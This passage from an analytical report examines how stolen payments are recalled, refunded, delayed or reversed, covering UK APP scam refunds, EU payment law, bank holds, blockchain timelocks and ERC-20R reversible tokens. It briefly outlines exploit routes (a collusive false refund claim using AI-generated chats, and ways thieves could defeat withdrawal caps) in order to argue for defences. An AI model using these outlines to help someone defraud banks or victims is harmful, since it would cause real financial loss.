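Recall and freezing programmes urge victims to report fraud quickly. The FBI writes that "time is of the essence", and Governance Now's *₹5,000 crore saved from suspected financial fraud* cites official advice that the first hour matters most. Brazilians have 80 days to contest a Pix payment, but Jornal de Brasília's *Contestação de Pix após golpe cresce* (2026) warns that acting quickly improves the chances of recovery. None of this advice includes recovery rates by hour, so a designer will need to work them out from the system's own records by comparing the time of each report with the balance left in the first account.

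Until then, a simple model can show what delay does. Suppose reports reach a fraud desk at random, the desk deals with them in order, and handling times vary. Suppose also that the money drains from the account at a steady rate. Of the money still there when the victim calls, the desk will on average freeze

share = (μ − λ) / (μ − λ + δ)

where *μ* is the number of reports the desk can handle in a day, *λ* the number that arrive, and *δ* the daily rate at which the money drains. If half the remaining money leaves every hour, *δ* is about 16.6. For a desk that can handle 100 reports a day, the results are:

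| Reports a day | Average time from report to freeze | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.2 hours | 55% |
| 95 | 4.8 hours | 23% |
| 99 | 24 hours | 6% |

The one-hour half-life is an assumption, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. A 19% rise in reports, from 80 to 95 a day, makes victims wait four times as long and cuts the money frozen per victim by more than half. At 110 reports a day, the desk never catches up. This overload is the main danger AI poses to recalls, because AI can multiply the number of frauds even if each one is no different from before.

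India's system seems to have coped so far with a rise in complaints, though its totals give only a rough test. Complaints rose from about 3,600 a day between March and December 2025 to about 5,100 a day in the first half of 2026, when the total saved reached ₹112 billion, according to a minister's reply reported by Outlook Money. The amount saved per complaint fell from about ₹37,000 to ₹32,000, but it had averaged about ₹33,000 before March 2025. The fall could reflect slower freezes, smaller thefts or both.

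### Whether AI tracing keeps pace

Banks have begun to buy AI tools that investigate payments after they clear. PYMNTS's *Banks Deploy AI to Chase Stolen Funds After Instant Payments Clear* (2026) reports that Nasdaq Verafin, which sells fraud detection software, has added two AI agents, one for fraud and one for money laundering, to automate investigators' work. This is a product announcement, so it is weak evidence that the agents recover more money. The article's claim that nobody can recall an instant payment is too strong, as Pix shows.

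In the model, tools like these raise *μ*. If they doubled the desk's capacity to 200 reports a day, the share of money frozen at 95 reports a day would rise from 23% to 86%. But thieves can automate too. If they halved the balance every ten minutes instead of every hour, the share would fall to 51%.

A bank's own AI cannot access accounts at other banks or make those banks respond. Brazil's tracing system addresses both problems with a shared directory and a duty to freeze funds on notice, neither of which requires especially sophisticated software. Without similar arrangements, the main benefit of buying a tracing agent is that a bank learns sooner where the money went. Brazil's central bank is also developing a machine-learning indicator of how likely a payment is to be fraudulent, but expects that work to continue into 2027.

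Automation can also shift the backlog to another bank. Brazilian customers can now contest a payment in their banking app without speaking to anyone, and each case may send notices to several providers, whose staff must judge them. By March 2026 the central bank had decided that the app feature needed a review, partly to prevent misuse. In September it gave merchants 80 days, up from 30, to contest fraudulent returns, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Como é a nova regra do Pix* (2026). Because providers block the money before they investigate, a backlog harms victims less than honest recipients, who cannot use their money until someone reviews the case.

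## Refunding victims without reversing the payment

When a recall fails because the account is empty, someone other than the thief can still repay the victim. Since 7 October 2024, Britain has made such refunds compulsory for many APP frauds. The transfer stays final, and the sending and receiving payment providers split the cost.

### How the British rule works

Suppose the buyer of the £400 bicycle paid by bank transfer. The buyer reports the fraud to their bank, which normally has five business days to refund them. The bank may deduct an excess of up to £100, and it collects half the refund from the bank that held the fake shop's account. With the full deduction, the buyer gets £300 and each bank covers £150. No provider has to refund more than £85,000 per claim, so someone who loses £100,000 has no right to the last £15,000.

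The Payment Systems Regulator set these terms for Faster Payments, and the Bank of England applied similar ones to CHAPS, Britain's system for large same-day payments. They protect individuals, businesses with fewer than ten staff, and charities with an income below £1 million. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, lists the exclusions: international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, and transfers between a victim's own accounts, unless someone else controlled the second account. The rule also excludes ordinary disputes with sellers. If a real shop sends a faulty bicycle, a buyer who paid by transfer has no claim, whereas one who paid by card could ask for a chargeback.

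Providers may refuse a refund if they can prove that the customer fell short of a "standard of caution" through gross negligence, not just ordinary carelessness. Under this standard, customers should pay attention to warnings, report the fraud promptly, answer their bank's questions and agree to a police report. Neither this exception nor the excess applies to customers whose vulnerability made it harder for them to protect themselves. Victims normally have 13 months to claim.

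Many large banks had already promised refunds under a voluntary code from 2019. In 2023, members of the code refunded 68% of what their customers lost to APP fraud, while other providers refunded 17%. The new rule therefore made the most difference to providers outside the code and to receiving banks, which had generally paid nothing.

### Why making banks pay can reduce fraud

A refund alone leaves the fraud as profitable as before. In the rule's first year, sending providers recovered some money in 28% of cases, but only 16% of the value of qualifying claims.

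Sharing the cost of refunds gives the receiving bank more to gain by stopping the payment. Suppose thieves receive £6 million a year through mule accounts at one bank, and the victims get £4 million of it refunded. A system that spots those accounts would cost the bank £1.5 million a year. Before the rule, the bank would have spent that to save other banks' customers money. Now it pays half the refunds, so the system saves it £2 million a year. Once the system is running, fewer attempts succeed and thieves cash out a smaller share of the money, which makes fraud less profitable.

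Splitting the cost also weakens each side's incentive. A £3 million system would still save more than it cost, but neither the sending banks nor the receiving bank would save enough to pay for it alone, so they would have to share the expense. Frontier Economics heard that larger providers were sometimes reluctant to help investigate low-value cases that smaller receiving providers wanted to pursue.

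One provider outside the old code told the evaluators that the new exposure led its chief executive to review its fraud controls. The firm introduced machine-learning models, held riskier payments and monitored incoming money more closely. Its losses were about 50% below its forecast. Members of the code more often said that the rule had sped up work they had already planned.

### Results from the first year

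Frontier Economics collected data from 23 providers, which handle 95% of Faster Payments, and compared scams from April to December 2023 with scams from October 2024 to September 2025. It left out the months between, when firms were preparing for the rule. The regression adjusted for the summer peak in fraud. To make the two periods comparable, Frontier counted only losses that victims reported within six months.

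On this measure, scam losses were about 21% lower, a reduction of £73 million a year. Losses per £1 million sent also fell, from £181 to £116, so a drop in the total amount sent doesn't explain the result. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, although it rose again in spring and summer 2025, mostly because of low-value scams.

The rule applied to every provider at once, so the study had no control group. Instead, the evaluators compared how much losses fell at different providers. The five providers that had received the most scam money relative to their payments cut that rate by between 52% and 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. This is what one would expect if liability caused the fall, since the worst performers had the most to lose. Some of the fall would probably have happened anyway, because a provider with an exceptionally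 bad nine months is likely to do better afterwards, but that seems unlikely to explain cuts of more than half at all five.

At the same time, in October 2024, a new law also gave providers longer to hold suspicious payments, and more firms had to check recipients' names. Frontier Economics thinks the name checks had little effect because the largest banks had introduced them years earlier.

The evaluators consider £73 million a conservative estimate because they think AI and the growth of online payments would otherwise have increased losses. That is possible, but consumer losses had already fallen from £485 million in 2022 to £460 million in 2023, according to the Frontier Economics technical report. If losses would have kept falling without the rule, the estimate is too high.

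### What the rule cost and where fraud may have moved

The share of losses that providers refunded rose from 54% to 65%. Because the losses themselves fell by about a fifth, total refunds stayed roughly the same, and the whole fall went to reducing victims' unrefunded losses. Providers' extra costs, an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year, came from running the scheme and preventing fraud, with prevention accounting for £31 million to £42 million. These estimates are based on 17 firms' own answers, and some of the spending would probably have happened anyway.

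Some fraud seems to have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses to international APP fraud from personal accounts were fairly stable until 2023, then rose from £21 million to £60 million by 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million over the same period. But these were already growing before the rule, and the data showing the 21% fall already include most of them. Frontier Economics therefore tested how much displacement would change its result.

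| Effect | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Fall in measured scam losses | +73 |
| Extra provider costs | −44 to −56 |
| **Net benefit** | **+17 to +29** |
| Fall in scams that victims report late, if it matches the measured fall | +18 |
| Rise in international scams, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
| **Net benefit with both assumptions** | **−4 to +8** |

The rule probably didn't cause the whole rise in international scams, so −£4 million is a pessimistic figure. Still, in money alone, the rule may only have broken even in its first year. The table leaves out the distress that victims avoided and the inconvenience to customers whose legitimate payments went through extra checks.

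The costs also varied between providers. Annual refunds fell by £14 million at one provider and rose by £18 million at another, and at one firm the increase was 2.6% of revenue. Smaller providers are less able to cover several large claims close together, so they may turn away customers they consider risky.

### Why UK Finance's figures went up

UK Finance, which represents the banks, reports that APP losses rose by 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million. (That implies about £484 million for 2024, more than the roughly £450 million it first published, so it has presumably revised its 2024 figure.) Much of the difference between UK Finance's figures and Frontier Economics's comes from how they date scams. UK Finance counts a scam in the year a provider closes the claim, and Frontier Economics in the month the victim paid. According to data from Refundee, a firm that represents fraud victims, investment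 scams take as long as 18 months on average to be reported, so many of the claims closed in 2025 concern payments that predate the rule.

Investment fraud losses rose by 40% to £221.5 million. The growth rates imply that this accounts for about £63 million of the £92 million overall rise. Other losses still rose by about 9%. This may be partly because UK Finance also counts international payments and larger businesses, which the rule excludes. UK Finance also compares 2025 with 2024, when banks were already preparing for the rule, while the evaluation compares it with 2023. Losses could easily have risen from 2024 and still be below 2023. Purchase scams rose by 20%, which fits the increase in low-value scams that the evaluators found in 2025.

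On the day the evaluation came out, UK Finance (2026) objected that transaction dates alone give an incomplete picture, because victims of romance and investment fraud often realise late that they have been defrauded. Romance victims make 9.7 payments on average before realising. The criticism is fair, and the evaluators concede that they can't yet measure the rule's effect on slow scams. But UK Finance's own figures can't measure it either, because they mix payments from before and after October 2024. A 2027 recount of scams from the rule's first year, including those reported late, would settle most of the disagreement.

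If investment fraud takes 18 months on average to come to light, many victims will miss the 13-month deadline. These victims tend to lose the most, and the first year's data are too early to show how many of them will miss it.

The published refund rates also differ, because each divides by a different total.

| Source | Share refunded | Share of what | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment Systems Regulator (2026) | 88% (£316 million) | Claims that qualify under the rule | October 2024 to March 2026 |
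| Frontier Economics | 65% | Confirmed APP fraud over Faster Payments, including many claims that don't qualify | January to September 2025 |
| UK Finance | 61% (£354 million) | All APP fraud, including international and business payments | 2025 |

The 88% overstates a victim's chances of a refund, because only 301,500 of the roughly 438,300 claims consumers made in those 18 months, or 69%, qualified. Refund rates also ranged from 21% of losses at one provider to 94% at another, partly because firms record claims differently. One provider cited lack of caution in over a quarter of its cases, while others never did.

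### Whether refunds make people careless

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the loss. Critics of compulsory refunds fear that customers who expect their money back will stop checking whom they pay, and that some will report frauds that never happened.

The regulator reports no sign that people have become significantly less cautious. Providers rejected 3% of claims for lack of care over the 18 months, and 2% in the first quarter of 2026. But providers told the evaluators that the standard of caution is hard to apply even when they think a customer was careless, so the low rejection rate may only mean that gross negligence is hard to prove.

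Low awareness of the rule is better evidence that most consumers weren't relying on refunds. In a survey in January 2025, three months after the rule began, only 24% of consumers knew about it. Only half of APP fraud victims asked for their money back. However, awareness will probably grow, and fraudsters have a reason to spread the news, since "your bank will refund you if anything goes wrong" can help them close a sale. The increase in low-value purchase scams is also roughly what moral hazard would produce, though the evaluators mention another possible reason: fraudsters now ask for several small payments instead of one large one.

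The excess gives buyers some reason to be careful with small purchases. At a provider that applies it in full, a victim who loses £90 gets nothing back, and the bicycle buyer loses a quarter of the price. Someone about to invest £50,000 would hardly notice it. Raising the excess on large payments would make those customers more careful only if they suspected a scam, and most victims of a convincing fake don't.

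Recorded false claims are rare. Providers rejected 0.2% of claims by number, and 0.5% by value, as first-party fraud. Banks attribute about 13% of card chargebacks to first-party fraud, but that is an estimate, while the 0.2% counts only cases a provider could prove. A few providers suspect that false claims have risen.

The scheme is open to a simple fraud. One person sends a friend £5,000, reports an investment scam and collects the refund, while the friend keeps the money. They could use AI to produce months of chat messages from an adviser who never existed. The weak point in this fraud is the friend's account, which the receiving bank now has good reason to examine. Providers should therefore check for earlier links between payer and recipient before paying large claims, and put less weight on screenshots.

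### What EU law already refunds

EU law strongly protects victims when a thief makes the payment. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-70/25* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) concerns a Polish woman selling something online who followed a link from a supposed buyer and typed her bank login into a fake site. The thief took about €700. Her bank refused to refund her because it considered her grossly negligent.

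The court ruled in October that the bank had to refund the customer first, with the same deadline and the same exception for suspected fraud by the customer as in British law. The bank can reclaim the money afterwards if it proves the customer was grossly negligent. As in America, a customer who is persuaded to send the payment themselves has no such right to a refund.

### What the Payment Services Regulation would add

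The European Commission proposed the Payment Services Regulation in 2023, and negotiators from Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, reached a deal in November 2025. The final compromise text, from April 2026, treats a payment as unauthorised if a third party started or altered it without the customer's consent, including by using login details obtained by fraud. That wording might help the owner of a hijacked AI agent, who could argue that the attacker started the payment.

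The main new right is a full refund for customers who pay because a fraudster posed as their payment provider. The provider would have to refund them within 15 business days, as The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports. Victims would have to report the fraud to the police and the provider. Under the Commission's original proposal, a customer who acted fraudulently or with gross negligence would get nothing.

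Parliament had wanted refunds for impersonation of any organisation, while the Council wanted them only for impersonation of the payment provider, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The Council's version prevailed. Thieves can easily adapt by using a cloned voice to pose as the police or the tax office, with nearly the same script. A rule like this could leave out most APP losses. In Britain, investment, purchase and romance scams, which don't normally involve a fake bank, made up about two thirds of those losses in 2025.

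Victims of those scams could still have a claim, because the November deal makes a provider liable for its customers' losses if it fails to put appropriate fraud prevention in place. The deal would also extend name checks to all credit transfers and require receiving providers to freeze suspicious payments.

The British and European approaches give banks different incentives. A British bank pays half the refund however good its monitoring was, so any control that saves it more in refunds than the control costs is worth buying. A European bank that meets the required standard owes nothing for most scams, so it has less reason to go beyond that standard. The European approach is fairer to careful banks, which don't have to pay for frauds they could not have stopped. But AI lets fraudsters change their methods quickly, and a written standard may fall behind, so the British approach seems better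 for preventing new kinds of fraud.

The EU text goes further than Britain's rule by placing duties on the online platforms where many scams begin. In Britain, 66% of APP cases start online and another 17% through phone calls and texts, but only payment providers pay for refunds. The November deal makes an online platform liable to a provider that has refunded a customer, if the platform knew about the fraudulent content and didn't remove it. Advertisers of financial services would also have to show the largest platforms that they are authorised to sell those services.

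A platform is liable only if someone has told it about the content. A fraudster can use AI to produce hundreds of versions of an advertisement and replace each one as it comes down, and the platform may owe nothing for a version that nobody has reported. Regulators can also act against platforms directly. In early December the Commission accused Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements, according to PYMNTS's *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections* (2026).

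| | British rule | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|
| APP fraud covered | Most scams between British accounts | Impersonation of the victim's provider; other scams if the provider's defences were inadequate |
| Maximum refund | £85,000, less an excess of up to £100 | The full amount |
| Time limit for the refund | 5 business days | 15 business days for impersonation |
| Who pays | Sending and receiving providers, half each | The liable provider, which may have a claim against an online platform |
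| Status | In force since 7 October 2024 | Not yet law |

The Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*), although Parliament's tracker still showed that step as pending. Parliament's economic committee approved the regulation on 1 December, and The Portugal Brief gives 14 December as the date of the final vote. If Parliament accepts the text unamended, the regulation must still be signed and published. Providers then get a transition period of well over a year, so the new refund rights are unlikely to apply before the second half of 2028.

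## Delaying a payment before it becomes final

Delaying a payment gives someone a chance to notice fraud while the payment can still be stopped, whereas a refund comes after the thief already has the money. Once the delay ends, the payment becomes final and the recipient can rely on it. The drawback is that honest customers have to wait too, unless the system can tell which payments are risky.

### Name checks, waits and limits at banks

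The quickest control is the name check, Confirmation of Payee. It targets redirection fraud, in which a criminal persuades someone to send a genuine payment, such as a builder's bill, to the wrong account. The largest British providers introduced the check from 2019, and Frontier Economics reports that it now covers about 99% of Faster Payments. The Payment Systems Regulator fined Bank of Ireland UK in February 2026 for missing the deadline to introduce it.

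Losses to invoice, chief executive and impersonation scams fell to record lows in 2025, according to UK Finance (2026), while losses to scams that often start online rose. Name checks would produce roughly this pattern, because a fraudster posing as a known supplier usually can't open an account in the supplier's name, whereas a fake shop can open one in its own. But banks also spent more on monitoring and customer education over the same years, so the figures don't show how much name checks contributed.

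A bank can also delay the first payment to a new payee, say by 12 hours, and let later ones go through at once. If a thief has taken over the account, the delay gives the real owner time to see an alert. A daily limit caps the loss if nobody sees the alert. With a limit of £2,000, a thief who goes unnoticed for three days can take at most £6,000 from an account holding £20,000. Neither control helps if the thief can switch it off with the stolen login, so a request to raise the limit should also have to wait.

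Frontier Economics lists payment holds among the controls that British providers have strengthened since 2023. Providers credited these controls with reducing losses, but the evaluation measured their combined effect, so it can't show how much of the 21% fall came from holding payments.

### Britain's power to hold a suspicious payment

Until October 2024, a British provider normally had to deliver a payment by the end of the next business day. It can now hold one until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises the providers, sets out the conditions in *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024).

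Suppose a customer orders an £8,000 transfer on a Thursday to someone claiming to be an investment adviser. The bank can delay the payment only if, by the end of Friday, it has reasonable grounds to suspect dishonesty by someone other than the customer. By then, it must also tell the customer about the delay, the reason for it and any information it needs from them. It can then hold the payment until the end of the following Wednesday, but only to contact the customer, the police or the receiving bank. If the bank learns on Monday that the payment is genuine, it must send the money then.

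While a bank delays a payment, the money stays in the customer's account and earns any interest due, but the customer can't spend it. If the delay makes the customer late with a credit card bill, the bank has to cover the charges. It doesn't have to compensate for wider losses, such as a missed investment. The power to delay covers sterling payments within Britain, and larger businesses can agree with their bank to opt out.

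The FCA's draft listed risk factors, but firms objected that the list would become outdated quickly and push them to hold any payment that matched it. In the final version, the FCA dropped the list and warned that an unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious. Firms that start payments from a customer's bank account on a shop's behalf also said that a shop might assume a delayed payment had failed and keep the goods, only for the money to arrive days later.

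### How many honest payments a hold catches

In June 2026 a member of Parliament asked how often banks use this power, and a minister replied in HM Treasury's *Payments* (2026) that the Treasury doesn't collect the data. The FCA expects firms to record the reason, length and outcome of every delay, so the banks should have the figures.

The best substitute is a forecast from before the power to delay payments existed. RPC's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), a review by the committee that checks the British government's cost estimates, reports that fraud alerts would arise on 0.04% to 0.24% of payments, or 2.7 million to 16.4 million, apparently per year. The government's best estimate was about 0.12%, roughly 8 million. An earlier version had put the range at 16 million to 27 million because of a spreadsheet error.

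Most alerts shouldn't lead to a long hold. UK Finance assumed that a tenth of them would need more time than the old deadline allowed. Applying that share to the government's best estimate means holding about one payment in 8,000.

Neither figure shows how many of the alerts are false, but a rough estimate is possible. About 34,700 scam payments still get through each month, or about 416,000 a year. Banks stop 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud. If they stopped APP fraud at the same rate, they would block about a million scam payments a year, and about one alert in eight would be for a real scam. UK Finance doesn't collect figures on prevented APP fraud, so nobody outside the banks can check this estimate.

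The harm to honest customers seems modest so far. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026), a presentation of findings on the refund rule, reports that stronger controls caused more interruptions in some cases, mainly for riskier payments such as those abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges. It found no clear evidence that people used Faster Payments less. But this evidence relies on interviews, and the evaluation did not cover the hold power or name checks.

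### Timelocks and two-key vaults

Blockchains have no fraud department to hold a payment, so programmers write the delay into the code. A timelock is a required delay between ordering an action and its taking effect. Someone with the right key submits the order, and the smart contract publicly records it with the earliest time it can run. During the delay, anyone can inspect the order and a designated person can cancel it. Timelocks suit rare decisions, such as replacing a contract's code, because few users mind waiting two days for them.

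A two-key vault applies the same idea to one owner's savings. In a Bitcoin design by Malte Möser, Ittay Eyal and Emin Gün Sirer, a withdrawal completes only after 24 hours, and until then the owner can use a second key to undo it. A thief who steals the first key can start a withdrawal, but can't finish it if the owner notices in time and uses the second key.

*ERC-20R and ERC-721R* (Wang, Wang and Boneh, 2022) discusses Reversecoin, a 2015 blockchain on which a second, offline key could either reverse a payment or confirm it immediately. A thief could steal that key or trick the owner into confirming the theft. A second key would be safer if it could cancel a withdrawal but not speed one up.

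### Capping what can leave a pool

Many smart contracts hold the pooled money of thousands of customers, and an attacker who finds a flaw can empty the pool in one transaction. A withdrawal cap limits how much money can leave the pool in a given period.

Suppose a pool holds $500 million and the contract limits withdrawals to 5% of that original amount, or $25 million, in any hour. If the operators notice a theft and pause the pool within an hour, the pool loses at most $25 million. Without a cap, the thief could take everything before anyone noticed. The table shows the largest possible loss for different caps and response times.

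| Hourly cap | Stopped within 1 hour | Within 6 hours | Within 24 hours | Time for customers to withdraw everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | Immediate |
| 20% | $100 million | $500 million | $500 million | About 5 hours |
| 5% | $25 million | $150 million | $500 million | About 20 hours |
| 1% | $5 million | $30 million | $120 million | About 100 hours |

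The last column shows the burden on honest customers. A low cap also makes a panic worse, because customers who fear for their money will rush to withdraw before others use up the hour's allowance. An attacker could use up the allowance on purpose to stop customers from withdrawing.

Two details can undermine the cap. If the allowance resets on the hour, a thief can take $25 million at 1.59 and another $25 million at 2.00, so the contract should count withdrawals over the previous 60 minutes. If the cap is 5% of the current balance instead of the original balance, a thief can raise it before stealing by borrowing a huge sum and depositing it briefly.

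The cap fails if the attacker can raise it. Someone who controls the pool's administrative keys can raise the cap to 100% in one transaction and take the $500 million in the next. This is a realistic danger, since the Drift thieves also had administrative control. To prevent it, the designer can put any increase behind a timelock of, say, 48 hours, while letting the operators lower the cap immediately. Shortening the timelock and replacing the code must also wait 48 hours, or the attacker will do one of those first. Someone must also watch the queue and hold a separate key that can cancel orders, or the attacker can wait out the two days.

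### How ERC-20R reverses a token payment

A cap protects a pool but does little for a customer who sends their own tokens to a thief. An early reversible token, drafted by Dean Eigenmann in 2018, let senders take their money back within 30 days. Wang and colleagues point out that a buyer could receive a service and reverse the payment 28 days after making it. In their own design, ERC-20R, which extends the ERC-20 standard that most Ethereum tokens follow, judges decide whether to reverse a payment.

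Each account has a reversible balance and a final balance. Incoming tokens go into the reversible balance and become final when the dispute window closes, which the paper puts at four days. The recipient can spend reversible tokens straight away, but whoever receives them next knows they might be reversed.

A victim starts by posting a freeze request that identifies the payment, links to evidence and includes a deposit. Only someone directly affected by the payment can post one. The contract then randomly picks perhaps 12 judges from a large pool, or more if the payment is large. The judges vote in secret and should decide within a day or two. If they reject the request, the victim loses the deposit.

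If the judges approve a freeze, the contract freezes the tokens and a trial begins, which may take weeks or months. The judges then either return the tokens to the victim or release them, and a victim who loses may have to compensate the other side from the deposit. The contract allows a freeze only while the payment is still inside the window, so even corrupt judges can't reverse an older payment. This protects recipients but shortens the time victims have. If the window is four days and the judges take two to approve a freeze, a victim must notice and report the theft within the first two days.

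### Freezing tokens that have moved on

The thief will usually have passed the tokens on before the freeze. In the simplest case, the contract starts with the first account that received them and freezes as much as it can there. It then assigns any shortfall to the accounts that this account paid, starting with the most recent payment, and assigns no account more than it received. It repeats this process at each of those accounts.

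Suppose a thief steals 100 tokens into account A. A sends 30 to B, then 50 to C, and keeps 20. C sends 40 on to D. The contract freezes the 20 at A, which leaves 80 to find. Working back from A's latest payment, it assigns 50 of those to C and 30 to B. C has only 10 left, so the contract freezes those and traces the other 40 to D. It also freezes 30 at B and 40 at D, which accounts for all 100.

Working backwards can look unfair. If an account holds 10 tokens, receives 10 stolen ones, then pays 10 to Xavier and later 10 to Yasmin, the whole claim falls on Yasmin. Wang and colleagues reply that there is no correct answer, because nobody can tell which 10 tokens were stolen.

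Splitting the claim evenly can also return too little to the victim. Suppose an account receives 10 stolen tokens, pays Xavier 10, receives another 10 stolen tokens and pays Yasmin 10. Yasmin is responsible for all of the second 10. If she also owed half of the first 10, she would owe 15 after receiving only 10. The victim would get 10 tokens from her and 5 from Xavier, for a total of 15 instead of 20.

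Wang and colleagues prove that their method always freezes exactly the stolen amount, provided that nobody has redeemed tokens, which destroys them, and there are no earlier freezes. Tokens can leave the system only through redemption, so whatever an account no longer holds must have gone to the accounts it paid. They also prove that no recipient is held responsible for money that reached the payer only after the payer had paid that recipient. If tokens move in a circle, the contract first cancels the loop, so 5 tokens sent and 3 returned count as 2 sent.

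Brazil's Pix needs every provider along the chain to confirm the fraud. ERC-20R, by contrast, keeps all the accounts in one contract, so it can trace and freeze stolen tokens in a single transaction, before the thief can react. It cannot trace other assets, however. To escape, a thief must swap the tokens for something that nobody can reverse, and a careful trader will refuse to complete that swap until four days have passed.

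The idea has had little testing. Wang and colleagues published a prototype but did not measure its performance. Melita, Matos and Pardal, in *Bonsai*, built a similar system and ran it on two test networks. On the cheaper one, it traced and reversed payments through five wallets in under 20 seconds for about $0.30. The same trial would have cost about $24 on Ethereum itself. Scripts stood in for the judges, so these times leave out the slowest part, people reading evidence.

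### What an early exit costs

A later version of ERC-20R has a 24-hour window. Exchanges and lending services will probably refuse tokens that might be reclaimed, so an honest recipient would have to wait a day to use them there. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *R-Pool and Settlement Markets for Recoverable ERC-20R Tokens*, propose a pool that buys such tokens at a discount and pays in final ones. Investors supply the final tokens and earn the discount if nobody reclaims what the pool bought.

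The price reveals how risky the market thinks a payment is. If the buyer of a token has a probability *p* of losing it, the buyer breaks even at a price of

x = 1 − p

A token with a 40% chance of being reclaimed is worth about 0.6 of a final one. Waiting also lowers a token's value, but at 5% annual interest a one-day wait lowers it by only about 0.014%, so the wait accounts for little of a 1% discount.

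That something else isn't always fraud. In the proposed pool, several firms rate the risk of each sale, and each of them must have its own money in the pool. The pool takes the median of their prices, *R*, and lowers it when final tokens run short:

price = R × min(1, (s ÷ v) ÷ κ)

Here *s* is the number of final tokens in the pool, *v* is the total number of tokens, and *κ* is the share of final tokens below which the price starts to fall. If *R* is 0.98 and *κ* is 40%, but only 20% of the pool's tokens are final, the seller gets 0.49. Most of that discount comes from the shortage of final tokens, so reading it as a 51% risk of fraud would be badly wrong.

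A thief could get a good rating for a clean account, put stolen tokens in it and then use the old rating to sell them to the pool. To prevent this, each account has a counter that goes up with every payment, and the pool rejects a rating if the counter has changed since the rating was issued.

More subtly, a thief can borrow and sell shares in the pool before the theft, then buy them back for less after the victim's claim has reduced their value. Combined with the theft, this could earn the thief more than stealing the same number of irreversible tokens. Wang and colleagues show that a cap on the pool's price removes this advantage, although the thief can still profit. If a thief can borrow at most 10% of the shares, a cap of about 0.91 is enough. But the cap applies to everyone, so an honest seller would lose 9% to avoid waiting a day, and most would rather wait.

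If a thief does swap stolen tokens for final ones through the pool, the victim gets the stolen tokens back, the thief keeps the final ones, and the pool's investors bear the loss. For the investors, this is more like a compulsory refund than a recovery, except that they chose the risk and charged for it. Investors who withdraw before the claim arrives may escape the loss, so they have a reason to withdraw at the first rumour of a theft.

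### Objections to making people wait

Delaying payments for a few days costs an ordinary shop little, although sellers complain that they can't use the money in the meantime. A shop that sells $10,000 of goods a day and waits four days for payment has $40,000 tied up. At 5% interest, that costs $2,000 a year, or about 0.05% of sales. Card payments already take a day or more to arrive and stay open to dispute for months.

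The objection is much stronger for traders and lenders, who may reuse the same money many times a day. Two reversible tokens can be swapped immediately, because if someone reclaims one, the other party can ask for theirs back. Wang and colleagues expect this to push other tokens to become reversible, but it could equally push traders towards irreversible ones.

Honest people further down the chain fare worse, since they can lose both the tokens and whatever they gave for them. Melita and colleagues propose insurance funded by a 5% fee on every payment. That fee would add £20 to the £400 bicycle and is about 150 times the rate of card fraud in Europe. The payout also grows with the years since a user's first payment, so newcomers would get little.

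The system for choosing and paying judges also needs careful design. ERC-20R pays judges the same however they vote and keeps their names secret until they have voted, which makes bribery harder, but it leaves open who may become a judge. Bonsai draws its judges from everyone who holds the token, so a thief could perhaps fill the jury by spreading a few tokens over thousands of accounts. Judges also face the same kind of fabricated evidence that banks face in card disputes.

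For banks, the most serious objection to delaying payments is that scammers coach their victims. A fraudster can tell a victim to add a new payee the day before, split a payment to stay under the limit, or lie when the bank calls. Firms warned the FCA that a customer who trusts the fraudster may pay through another bank. AI strengthens this objection because keeping a victim engaged for four days used to take a person's time, and a chatbot can now do it for almost nothing.

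A delay will persuade these victims only if the bank also talks to them and explains what it suspects. The FCA's guidance allows banks to use the delay to talk customers out of paying. A delay alone works better against scams that depend on urgency, such as the deepfake frauds that can reach the transfer within half an hour of first contact, because an employee who has a night to reconsider may call the real boss.

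### How long the window should be

The window before a payment becomes final should be long enough for most victims to notice the fraud, but the published designs don't base its length on data about how quickly victims notice. The R-Pool paper shortens ERC-20R's four-day window to 24 hours. Melita and colleagues call their own choice of four days somewhat arbitrary, and suggest that a network could choose one hour for speed or a day for less watchful users.

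A designer can choose a better delay by looking at how long victims in past fraud cases took to report the payment. These times show what share of the stolen money each extra day would have protected. Measuring money rather than victims matters because, according to Frontier Economics, the scams that take longest to report are also larger on average. A window long enough for 60% of victims to report may therefore protect far less than 60% of losses.

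The designer should lengthen the delay until another day would cost more than it saves. Suppose a system carries $100 million a day, of which fraudsters steal $100,000. Victims notice 30% of the stolen money within a day and another 10% on the second day, and the system can return whatever they notice before the payment becomes final. Holding every payment for a day costs about $14,000 in interest. The first day of delay saves $30,000 and the second saves only $10,000, so the delay should last one day.

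If the system instead delays only the riskiest 1% of payments by value, and these contain half the fraud, each day of delay costs about $140 in interest. The second day still saves $5,000, so a longer window makes sense. Interest understates the harm to someone whose house purchase falls through, but the example shows that choosing which payments to delay matters more than choosing how long to delay them.

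Any delay short enough to be tolerable is too short to catch most investment and romance scams. Investment scams may take 18 months on average to come to light, and no seller will wait that long to be paid. Someone other than the victim therefore has to notice the scam, and each later payment gives them another chance. If the bank holds the third of a romance victim's nearly ten payments and persuades the victim to stop, the victim keeps the money from that payment and from the six or seven that would have followed.

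## Recovering stolen funds on a blockchain

Once a blockchain transfer is final, the stolen tokens sit at an address that only the thief's private key is supposed to control. The victim can still get them back if someone else has power over them, such as the whole network, its validators, a council, an application, a token issuer or police who find the key. Sometimes the thief returns the money.

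Published recovery totals often combine frozen money, returned money and relief. The thief can no longer move frozen money, but its owners may never get it back. Returned money has reached its owners. Relief reimburses them from other people's funds.

### Changing a whole network's record

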